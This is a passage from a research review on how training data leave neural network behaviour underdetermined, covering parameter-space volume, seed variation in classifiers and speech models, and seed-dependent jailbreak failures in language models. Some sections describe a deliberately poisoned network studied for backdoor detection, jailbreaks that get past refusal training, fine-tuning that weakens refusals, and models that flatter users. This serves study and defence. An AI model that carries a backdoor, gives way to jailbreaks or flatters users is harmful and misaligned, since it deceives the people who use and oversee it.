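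The theorem assumes that the parameters lie in a region of finite volume and that the training examples are drawn independently from the distribution that defines the error. It also compares two averages over possible training sets, whereas a developer has only one training set. The ratio of these averages can differ greatly from the average share of bad fits. Suppose two training sets are equally likely. The exact fits to the first occupy a volume of 100, of which 1 is bad, and the exact fits to the second occupy a volume of 1, all of it bad. The ratio of the averages is 2/101, or about 2%, but the average share of bad fits is 50.5%.

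To extend the limit to the average share, Martinetz and Martinetz must therefore also assume that the share of bad fits does not tend to be higher for training sets with a smaller total volume of exact fits. They did not prove this, but it held in every experiment in which they tested it. In one experiment, they drew random weights for networks with 120 weights until they had 1,000 networks that each fit a different set of 30 examples. More than three quarters of these networks were wrong on less than 20% of new inputs, and only one was wrong on more than 40%. Networks with 1,200 weights gave nearly the same results.

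Gradient descent doesn't sample exact fits at random. Martinetz and Martinetz reply that bad fits are so rare that gradient descent would need an extremely strong bias towards them to reach them consistently. The random-label experiment shows that a bad starting point can create such a bias.

### Random sampling compared with gradient descent

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison between guess and check and SGD and traced the earlier agreement to a poor choice of starting weights. With each method, they produced 2,000 small networks that correctly classified 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s. The randomly sampled networks averaged 82.8% test accuracy. The SGD networks averaged 83.6% when their starting weights were spread evenly between −1 and 1, as in the experiments of Chiang and colleagues, but 96.3% with the standard,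 smaller starting weights.

Large starting weights slow SGD because they produce large gaps between the logits. If an example is classified correctly with a gap of g, its gradient with respect to the logits is proportional to 1/(1 + e^g), which is 0.27 for a gap of 1 and 0.00005 for a gap of 10. Training therefore almost stops once every example is classified correctly, even if the boundary between the classes runs very close to some of them.

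Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from randomly sampled networks that already fit the training data exactly, and this improved nearly all of them on test images. They conclude that the networks SGD finds take up only a small part of the minimum-loss set. They object to Mingard and colleagues' argument because its approximation requires infinitely wide networks.

The hypothesis looks better with more training data. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used methods from physics to estimate how much of parameter space has each combination of training loss and test score. At low training loss, the most common test scores generally matched or beat those of networks trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one of their examples it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

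Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reconcile these findings by varying the size of the dataset. Their networks have weights that can only be +1 or −1, so the volume of a region is the number of settings in it. The smallest network has 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 settings, far too many to list. They count them with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and continually estimates how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk always accepts a move to a combination that seems rarer, but it accepts a move to one that seems a thousand times more common only once in a thousand attempts. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true relative counts.

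Fashion-MNIST replaces the MNIST digits with pictures of clothes, also in ten classes. For the smallest network, the most common test accuracy among exact fits compares with the test accuracy from full-batch gradient descent as follows.

| Training examples | MNIST, random sampling | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random sampling | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
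| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On MNIST the gap narrows from 30 points to 13.5, and on Fashion-MNIST from 27 to 9. One deeper network instead had a wider gap on MNIST at 600 examples than at 300. Much of gradient descent's success with little data therefore comes from its implicit bias, but with more data an average exact fit does nearly as well. Nobody has made the same count for networks with ordinary weights on full-sized datasets.

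Exact fits with accuracy far below or far above the most common value are extremely rare, and the fits that gradient descent finds are among the far more accurate ones. An estimate of what is typical in the minimum-loss set may therefore not describe the networks that developers train.

The effect of network size is also unsettled. Peleg and Hein found that width hardly affected randomly sampled networks and that depth made them worse. Pakman and colleagues found that width helped slightly and depth had mixed effects. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified setting where the network is a product of matrices, and proves that guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth there.

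### Measuring the volume around one network

Random sampling cannot reach a network trained on a large dataset, but it is possible to start from a trained network and ask how far its weights can change before it behaves differently. Scherlis and Belrose define the local volume of a network as the probability that random starting weights fall in the region around it where

- a chosen cost stays below a threshold, and
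- a straight line from the network to any point of the region stays inside the region.

The cost function can be the training loss, but Scherlis and Belrose mostly use the KL divergence averaged over a sample of inputs. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ.

The two-weight network has a training loss of 5·(w1 − 2)². The region around the network with w1 = 2 and w2 = 0 where this loss stays below a threshold of 0.05 is a strip in which w1 lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and w2 has any value. The strip's area is infinite, but if the starting weights are normally distributed with variance 1, they fall in it with a probability of about 1.1%.

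To estimate the volume in a large network, Scherlis and Belrose pick random directions and search along each one for the distance r at which the cost reaches the threshold. With n parameters and an ordinary uniform volume, the estimate is proportional to the average of

r^n.

Raising r to this power makes the estimate extremely sensitive to the longest distances. With 3.4 million parameters, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10^14,700 times as much. A random sample almost always misses the directions in which r is longest, so the estimate is usually far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flat directions more often, using gradient records that the optimiser already keeps, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. The probability of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 10^(−m), so the result is in effect a lower limit.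 For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a local volume of one in 10^360,000,000.

They then compared a normal image classifier with a "poisoned" one of 3.4 million parameters. The poisoned network's training loss had an extra term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. It still fit the ordinary training data but did worse on new images. Its estimated local volume was smaller, even when they measured it on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that only a particular input sets off.

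They caution that they don't know how close the estimates are to the true volumes. The estimates are lower limits, so comparing them cannot prove which volume is larger. The poisoned network also had the larger estimated volume for much of training, and its estimate fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps.

A large volume also doesn't show that a network is safe. The strip around the two-weight network is large because w2 is unconstrained, which also leaves the output at (1, 1) unconstrained. Scherlis and Belrose found a real case of this in a small network for handwritten digits. Some pixels never lit up in the images they used to measure its behaviour, so the weights from those pixels could take any value without affecting the measurement. If those pixels lit up when the network was in use, the weights could change its answer.

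### Wrong labels and additional correct data

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured how volume changes with the training data. They defined volume as the size of the region where the training loss stays below a threshold, usually 0.1, and used 500 random directions per network to measure it. When they added wrongly labelled images to subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting networks still fit the original images but had smaller volumes. Adding about 3% was enough to reduce the volume noticeably, except with some random seeds on CIFAR-10.

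This agrees with the volume hypothesis, but their next result complicates the idea that networks in larger regions generalize better. They trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 correctly labelled MNIST images, then measured each network's volume using only the loss on the smallest dataset, whose 60 images every network fits. The network trained on only those 60 images had the largest volume and a test accuracy of about 67.5%. The network trained on all 60,000 had a much smaller volume and a test accuracy of 97.7%.

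A minimum is flat if a small change to the weights hardly raises the loss, and sharp if it raises the loss a lot. Many researchers have linked flat minima to good performance on new data. But on the 60 images, the best network sits at a sharp minimum, and training doesn't find it even though it belongs to the minimum-loss set. More data removes the large regions around worse networks, until the region around a better one is the largest left.

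In two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and arithmetic with remainders, training on larger datasets sometimes produced networks with smaller volumes than others that also fit the data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such small regions, with a large total volume. If so, the hypothesis could still hold, but it would be harder to test, because measuring the region around one network does not show how many similar regions exist.

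A small volume is therefore ambiguous for a developer, because it can result from wrong labels or from a large amount of good data. In the arithmetic task, the volume shrank steadily during long training while test accuracy rose.

### Rare failures in networks that count as good

All these studies score a network by its average error or accuracy, usually on data like the training data. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a network generalises well depends on the inputs used to judge it as well as on the training set. A network with one rare and severe failure can therefore belong to the large part of the minimum-loss set that counts as good.

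The formula of Martinetz and Martinetz shows how weakly training data acts on such networks. Consider all parameter settings that give a disastrous answer on one input in a million and the right answer on the rest. The average share of them that survives 50,000 random examples is

(1 − 0.000001)^50,000 ≈ 0.95.

If the settings with the rare failure had the same volume as the flawless settings before training, they would still make up about 49% of the combined volume afterwards. Training shrinks the volume of settings that are wrong on 20% of inputs by a factor of more than 10^4,800. Shrinking the volume of settings with the rare failure a thousandfold takes about 6.9 million examples. If the failure occurs only on inputs that the training distribution never produces, such as a machine fault that nobody recorded, no number of examples shrinks that volume.

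The theorem's limit doesn't help here. A network with this failure counts as bad only if ε is one in a million, and with 50,000 examples the limit is then at least 0.975, whatever g is.

Another reason severe rare failures might be uncommon is that a network with a narrow bump may need an unusual combination of weights. Pakman and colleagues cite several studies in which random weights mostly produced simple functions. But the experiments described here could hardly have detected such failures. A test set of 10,000 images would almost certainly miss an input that occurs once in a million. Pakman and colleagues also grouped test accuracies into steps of ten images, so networks that differed by one disastrous answer would usually fall in the same group. In Scherlis and Belrose's estimates, an average KL divergence of 0.01 allows a divergence of nearly 10 on one input in a thousand, which is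 enough to change a confident answer.

Sampling could provide a limited guarantee if researchers scored each network on the dangerous inputs instead of on average accuracy. If they drew 1,000 exact fits at random and none failed on any input in a stated list, they could say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of exact fits fail on that list. The guarantee would hold only for that way of sampling networks and for the inputs on the list. It would not carry over to a network trained by gradient descent, which can end up in an unusual part of the minimum-loss set, as experiments by Peleg and Hein and by Liu and colleagues show in opposite directions.

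## Classifiers and speech recognisers trained again with a new random seed

Developers usually train a network once and deploy it. To see how much of its behaviour is due to chance, researchers repeat the training with the same data, architecture and settings, and change only the random seed. They compare the networks on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, and on inputs that differ from the training data in some known way. If the networks score about the same on the held-out examples but differently on the other inputs, training has not determined how a network behaves there. The researchers do not try to produce a bad network, unlike Liu and colleagues, who pretrained networks on random labels.

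### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Because the definition uses held-out error instead of training loss, it also covers networks that never fit their training data exactly.

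A mismatch between the training data and the task can also make a model fail. For example, if doctors draw ink marks around suspicious moles, a classifier that learns to look for ink will do well in training and badly on unmarked skin. Such a mismatch should harm every training run in the same way, whereas underspecification makes the runs differ.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard model of epidemics, which has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average infection duration D. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only this difference. It is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10 days, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2 days. But the first pair of values gives an epidemic that peaks with about 30% of the population infected, and the second gives a peak of about 4.5%. The pair that the fit returns depends on the starting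 values.

For image classifiers, they trained ResNet-50, a standard network, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger pretrained network, 30 times, varying the seed and the distribution of the initial weights. They then tested the networks on corrupted copies of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between runs, both in percentage points.

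| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unchanged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread between runs is more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on unchanged ones. Accuracy on unchanged images hardly predicted which runs would do well on corrupted ones, so a developer could not have picked the better networks from their ordinary test scores.

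Average accuracy also hides much of the disagreement between runs. The ResNet-50 runs have almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but on average, two of them give different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 16% on the ordinary ImageNet test.

The medical results are similar but come from smaller samples. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed only in their initial weights at fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but not for the new one.

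Ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions differed in accuracy on particular skin types. For one type, with 798 images, the variation was larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03). But D'Amour and colleagues tested four skin types, and if the tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time. They describe this result as exploratory.

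### One hundred copies of BERT

A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had found a much wider spread. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must label each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

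Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. Accuracy on pairs of this kind ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was similar across runs on most other kinds of HANS pair.

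*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 models. The models that relied on shared words and the models that used sentence structure lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Depending on the seed, training had therefore reached one of two distinct kinds of solution, which scored almost the same on familiar data.

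### How much of the spread is real

A test set is a finite sample, so two equally good networks can score differently on it by chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much of the spread between seeds comes from this chance variation. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Scores on the 10,000 test images differed by 1.4 percentage points between the best and worst runs, and their standard deviation was about 0.15 points.

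He then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so training many times and keeping the best-scoring network would have been almost useless.

To separate luck from real differences in quality, Jordan used the formula

σ² = n/(n − 1) · [V − (1/n²)·Σ p_i(1 − p_i)],

where σ² is the variance between runs in true accuracy, n is the number of test images, V is the variance between runs in test accuracy, and p_i is the share of runs that get image i wrong. The sum gives the variance that would arise if each run's mistakes were independent of one another. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 images are toss-ups, each wrong in half of the runs, and that every run agrees on the rest. Test accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 0.16 points, even though no run is better than any other.

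In Jordan's experiment, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points across runs. Independent mistakes alone would give 0.145 points, so real differences in accuracy have a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points.

On unfamiliar data, much more of the spread between runs is real. Jordan trained another network 1,000 times on ImageNet and estimated the real standard deviation at 0.034 points for ordinary test images and 0.257 points for ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. With that spread, one would expect the best and worst of 50 runs to differ by more than a point on the drawings. His results support the claims about unfamiliar inputs and weaken the concern about average accuracy on familiar ones. They do not show that the networks compute the same function, because runs with equal accuracy still make mistakes on different images.

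### Six runs of a speech recogniser

In speech recognition, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) found a very large contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The researchers fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, which combines an audio encoder with a language model, on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. They kept the encoder fixed and trained only the part that connects it to the language model and some small added components. Six runs differed only in their seed.

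The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The six runs differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a public collection of recordings from many speakers. Choosing the run with the lowest error on LibriSpeech would have meant choosing the one with the highest error on Common Voice. Three runs of a model with four times as many parameters differed by up to 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

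To separate training variation from measurement noise, Ginjala and colleagues estimated the noise with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set of the same size from the existing recordings, with replacement, and recalculates the result for one trained network. They compared the range of these results with the range across seeds. For Black speakers, who had the highest error rate in a second dataset, the bootstrap range was 1.76 points and the range across the six seeds was 4.68 points.

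They also enlarged a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. More recordings reduce measurement noise but should not change real differences between networks. The bootstrap range for the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates became nine times narrower, while the standard deviation between seeds fell only slightly, from 1.273 to 1.219.

Image generators also vary between training runs. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), retraining the same generator changed a standard measure of image quality 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from one trained generator did.

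The speech study was mainly about fairness, but it also suggests a rule for comparing two systems that were each trained once. If scores have a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2·σ, so runs that differ only in seed will score within 1.96·√2·σ ≈ 2.77·σ of each other in 95% of cases. For the gap between ethnic groups, relative to the overall error rate, σ was 0.108, so a difference of less than about 0.30 between two systems could be due to the seed alone. Ginjala and colleagues caution that six runs give only a rough estimate of σ.

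The seed mattered less for most of the fairness measures when the training data was 960 hours of more varied recordings. But the spread in the ethnic gap grew by a factor of 1.37 when the clean recordings increased from 100 to 460 hours. Training on the same recordings three times instead of once didn't reduce the spread either.

### Seeds and proofs of robustness

Networks can also have matching average scores but different worst-case behaviour. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) trained ten small classifiers of handwritten digits with different seeds. It then ran a verifier on each of 100 test images. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that changing each pixel by up to a given amount cannot alter the network's answer.

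The ten networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At a change of 0.007 per pixel, the verifier proved on average 54.3% of the images safe, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. The spread in accuracy is small partly because Le and Cao stopped each run when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. The spread in robustness may partly reflect how easy each network is to analyse, since the verifier had only five minutes per image and an image without a proof may still be safe.

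Le and Cao argue against simply choosing the seed with the most proofs. When they split the 100 images into halves, the correlation between a network's results on the two halves was 0.97 or more for digits, but as low as 0.31 for classifiers that look for frost in images of Mars. A high count on one set of images therefore doesn't reliably predict a high count on another. Each proof remains valid for the network and image it covers, however the developer chose the network, but the variation makes predictions about unchecked images and networks not yet trained less reliable.

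### Measuring disagreement in the Rashomon set

The Rashomon set takes its name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. As Ganesh and colleagues recount, Leo Breiman brought the term into statistical modelling in 2001. In a common definition, the set contains every model f of a given type with

L(f) ≤ L* + ε,

where L is the error on held-out data, L* is the lowest error that any model of that type achieves, and ε is a chosen tolerance. The minimum-loss set has the same form but uses the training loss. When members of the Rashomon set give different predictions for the same input, researchers speak of predictive multiplicity.

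*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement about a single yes-or-no decision by its conflict ratio, the share of models on the minority side. Suppose ten equally accurate models assess four job applicants, and 10, 9, 5 and 0 of the models, respectively, recommend interviewing them. The conflict ratios are 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0. Ambiguity, an older measure, is the share of cases on which at least two models disagree. Here it is 50%, or 25% if only conflict ratios above 0.4 count as disagreement.

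The EU's AI Act calls for providers of high-risk systems to give information about accuracy for specific persons as well as overall. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose conflict ratios as one way to provide this. An applicant with a ratio of 0.5 would get the opposite decision from half of the equally good models, which an overall accuracy figure would not show.

Adding models to the comparison can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so its value means little unless the number of models is given. In the BERT experiment with 100 models, any two models disagreed on about 7% of the MNLI sentence pairs on average, but on 28% of the sentence pairs some models were right and others wrong.

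### Which random choices matter

A seed usually controls several random choices at once. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied them one at a time: the initial weights, the order of the data, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. For each setting, they trained 100 networks and kept those whose accuracy was within a tolerance of the best.

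On tabular data, varying the initial weights generally produced more disagreement than varying the data order or dropout, even though it often left fewer networks within the tolerance. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree, as is the dimension of the minimum-loss set. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, where the average network was about 86% accurate, but was mostly below 20% on Fashion-MNIST.

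Fixing the initial weights doesn't stop runs from differing. In the speech study, every run started from identical weights, and 78% of the seed's effect on the ethnic gap remained with dropout switched off, so the order of the data was probably the main cause. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of one starting weight can produce as much disagreement as a new seed, though this depended on the length of training. A developer who fixes every random choice can reproduce a network, but its outputs on unfamiliar inputs are just as arbitrary.

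Frohnapfel and colleagues found that changing the seed while keeping the data fixed can miss most of the disagreement between models. They created a dataset in which half of the points have labels that are effectively coin tosses, so models should split evenly on those points. They then trained 10,000 decision trees, a simpler type of model, on the same 8,000 examples, varying the seed and several settings. The trees mostly agreed with one another, even on the coin-toss points. When each tree had a fresh sample of 8,000 examples, the trees split about evenly on those points. Even 200 trees came close to an even split when each was trained on 800 examples drawn at random from the original 8,000.

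A model trained on a different sample may not fit the original examples, so it can belong to the Rashomon set but not the minimum-loss set. Resampling therefore shows how much a prediction depends on which examples the developer collected, as well as how much it can vary among models that fit the original examples.

### Seed spread as a lower bound

If two runs differ by 8.57 points, the full set of equally good networks contains differences at least that large. The observed spread is thus a lower bound, apart from measurement noise. It isn't an upper bound, even for further runs of the same procedure. Barring ties, the score of a new run falls outside the range of n earlier runs with probability

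2/(n + 1),

which is 29% after six runs and 2% after 100. Similarly, if none of six runs fails on a particular input, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 40% of seeds would fail on it. With 100 runs, the limit is about 3%.

These limits apply only to networks that the same training procedure would produce. Accuracy varied by 1.4 points across Jordan's 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10, whereas pretraining on random labels lowered a classifier's accuracy on the same images by 29 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The networks and training settings differed, but the comparison suggests how far networks trained from ordinary seeds can be from the extremes of the minimum-loss set. D'Amour and colleagues accordingly call their repeated runs a conservative indicator. A later section covers methods that train networks to disagree as much as possible.

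Repeated runs also reveal nothing about inputs that nobody tests. McCoy and colleagues found the failures on swapped sentences because they used a test designed to catch that shortcut. Some weaknesses are specific to one network, and a standard test would probably miss them. D'Amour and colleagues studied simplified networks in which the hidden weights are random and only the output weights are trained. They showed that a small input shift chosen for one network can triple its error while hardly affecting another with different random weights and the same ordinary test error.

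Shared mistakes can be common too. All 100 copies of BERT gave a wrong answer on 526 of the 9,815 MNLI test pairs.

### Reconciling models that disagree

When good models make conflicting predictions, a developer can try to correct them until they agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) tested three methods for doing this on 25 models of various types that predict probabilities, such as a person's probability of reoffending. Pairwise reconciliation was the most effective.

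1. Find the two models that disagree most on a validation set, which is labelled data kept out of training.
2. Select the cases where one model's prediction exceeds the other's by more than a threshold.
3. Check which model has the larger error on those cases, and shift its predictions towards the true outcomes and the average of all the models.
4. Keep the shift only if it reduces the error by a set amount, and then apply it to new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction.
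5. Repeat with the next pairs.

Suppose one model predicts 0.7 and another 0.4 for a group of cases, 45% of which turn out positive, and the average prediction of all the models is 0.5. The first model is further from the observed rate. If the outcomes and the average get equal weight, its predictions move down by 0.225, to 0.475.

On four datasets, this cut by 91% to 99.8% the share of cases on which two models differed noticeably. Accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6% relative to averaging the models. But predictions moved only 1% to 5% closer to the outcomes of similar cases, because mistakes that the models share don't create differences between them. A second method corrects each model separately, using the outcomes of nearby validation cases. It moved predictions 6% to 14% closer to those outcomes but somewhat reduced accuracy.

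The third method changes labels that the models, on average, confidently contradict. This helps if the label is wrong, as McCoy and colleagues suspect for some of the 526 pairs that every copy of BERT missed. Others have correct labels but require counting or knowledge of the world, and changing those labels would train models to repeat the shared mistake.

All three methods need labelled cases like the ones on which the models disagree. If two copies of the two-weight network have w2 at 1 and at −1, and x2 is zero throughout the validation set, the copies agree on every validation case. Pairwise reconciliation therefore changes neither of them, and at (1, 1) they still output 3 and 1.

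## Language models and reward models from separate training runs

Developers control how a language model behaves mainly through its training examples. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that most alignment methods, which aim to make a model do what people want, work this way too. Some fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Others collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred kind. In both cases, developers shape the data, and training finds parameters that fit the data. The paper warns that training may reach, among the many settings that fit about equally well, one that is simpler than the intended solution and dangerous in situations the data did not cover.

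They support this warning with a result from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Suppose that one region of parameter space contains the intended solution, and another contains a simpler solution with a slightly higher loss. After n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simpler region is approximately

Δλ·log n − Δℓ·n,

where Δλ is the difference in complexity and Δℓ the difference in loss per example. The second term grows faster, so the intended solution wins eventually, but this can take a lot of data. With Δλ = 10 and Δℓ = 0.001, the simpler solution stays more probable up to about 117,000 examples. So even if the intended behaviour is the only one with the lowest possible loss, a dataset can be too small to select it.

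The theory shows only what could happen. Gradient descent doesn't choose parameters by Bayesian probability, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment with transformers, the networks behind language models, in which training approached the simpler of two solutions first and the more complex one later. The theory also doesn't show that the simpler solution is dangerous. But researchers can test whether training data fully determine a model's behaviour. If they don't, models from separate training runs on the same data may behave differently, and a search among models with equally low loss may find one that behaves better. Agreement between runs would not refute the argument, because every run could reach the same simple and dangerous solution.

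### Divergence between seeds during pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models trained with five different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At many points during pretraining, they measured how much the predictions of same-size models differed, using the average KL divergence over 4,662 tokens of text. KL divergence is zero when two predictions are identical. If one model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.51.

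The models went through four phases.

1. Up to about step 16, they gave all tokens nearly the same probability, so they differed little.
2. Between steps 16 and 256, they learned how common each token is, without using the context. They became much more alike.
3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use the context, each in its own way, and moved sharply apart.
4. After that, they slowly became more alike again, and larger models did so faster. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

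The loss fell throughout, even while the models' predictions were becoming less alike. For example, suppose a sentence ends in "tea" half the time, in "coffee" half the time, and never in "soup". Two untrained models give each word a probability of one third. Later, one model gives "tea" 0.7 and "coffee" 0.3, and the other gives "tea" 0.3 and "coffee" 0.7. Each model's divergence from the true probabilities has fallen from 0.41 to 0.09, but the divergence between the two models has risen from 0 to 0.34.

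The amount of disagreement between the models varied widely from word to word. On rare words, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. They also disagreed more about nouns, verbs and adjectives than about words such as "the" and "of". Whether an answer is harmful usually depends on the nouns and verbs, so an average over all words may understate the disagreement that matters for safety. Fehlauer and colleagues used only a small sample of English text, but they saw a similar pattern on a test of grammar.

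### Refusals across pretraining runs

After pretraining, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a rewording of a harmful request that gets past this training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model that fails on the same requests.

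They started from 75 existing one-billion-parameter models, pretrained on 25 different collections of text, or "data recipes", with three seeds for each. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 reworded harmful requests, and used a classifier to measure how often the model failed to refuse.

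The table shows the correlation between two models' failure rates across these requests, corrected for the noise from having only 20 responses. The last column covers the requests on which one model failed at least 90% of the time, and gives the share on which the other model did too.

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Reliable failures that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
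| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Going by the squared correlations, one model's failures account for 97% of the variation in another's when both come from the same pretraining run, 66% when they come from separate runs on the same data, and 61% when their data differ. The order is the same in all 25 data recipes. Even models with nothing in common largely agree, because nearly all of them refuse the plainest requests and fail on the most effective jailbreaks.

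The data matter more for how often a model fails. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in overall failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the safety examples. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%. Two models can both fail on 30% of requests without failing on the same ones, so a developer could choose data that lower the failure rate and still not know which requests the model will fail on. Comparing failure rates also takes several runs, because comparing two data recipes using one model from each reversed the order given by averages over six models in 23.4% of cases.

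The seed explains little of this. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from the same seed, with the same initial weights and data order. GPU computations are not exactly repeatable, and in a separate test, runs from one seed differed slightly after the first step. By the end of pretraining, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed. After safety training, models from different runs of this seed correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a single run. Fixing the seed is therefore not enough to reproduce a model's failures at this scale.

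The safety examples may determine only how a model responds to requests like those in the examples. Its responses to stranger requests would then depend on its starting weights, much as w2 keeps its starting value in the two-weight network. If so, models that start from the same weights would fail on the same requests, whatever the order of the examples. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Chang and colleagues also cite a contrary 2021 finding by Zhong and colleagues that BERT's predictions changed more with a new fine-tuning seed than with a new pretraining seed.

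Further fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, by an amount that depends on the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning models on the same data with five seeds. Harmfulness scores varied most for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, from 0.73 to 0.82. But every model became considerably more harmful after fine-tuning, whichever seed was used.

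The classifier in the study of 150 models missed many refusals, and correcting for this lowers the average failure rate from about 53% to 28%. These mistakes don't seem to explain the main result, that models from the same pretraining run agree more than models from different runs. The result held when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses themselves. It also held when they replaced the safety data with a different set.

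Jailbreak test results therefore apply mainly to the model tested. They are enough if a developer deploys that exact model, but a model from a new pretraining run on the same data needs its own tests.

### Predicting misbehaviour from the data

If the training data largely determine how often a model misbehaves, a forecaster should be able to predict this by reading the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattering the user. For each combination, a forecaster estimated the probability that fine-tuning would clearly increase the misbehaviour.

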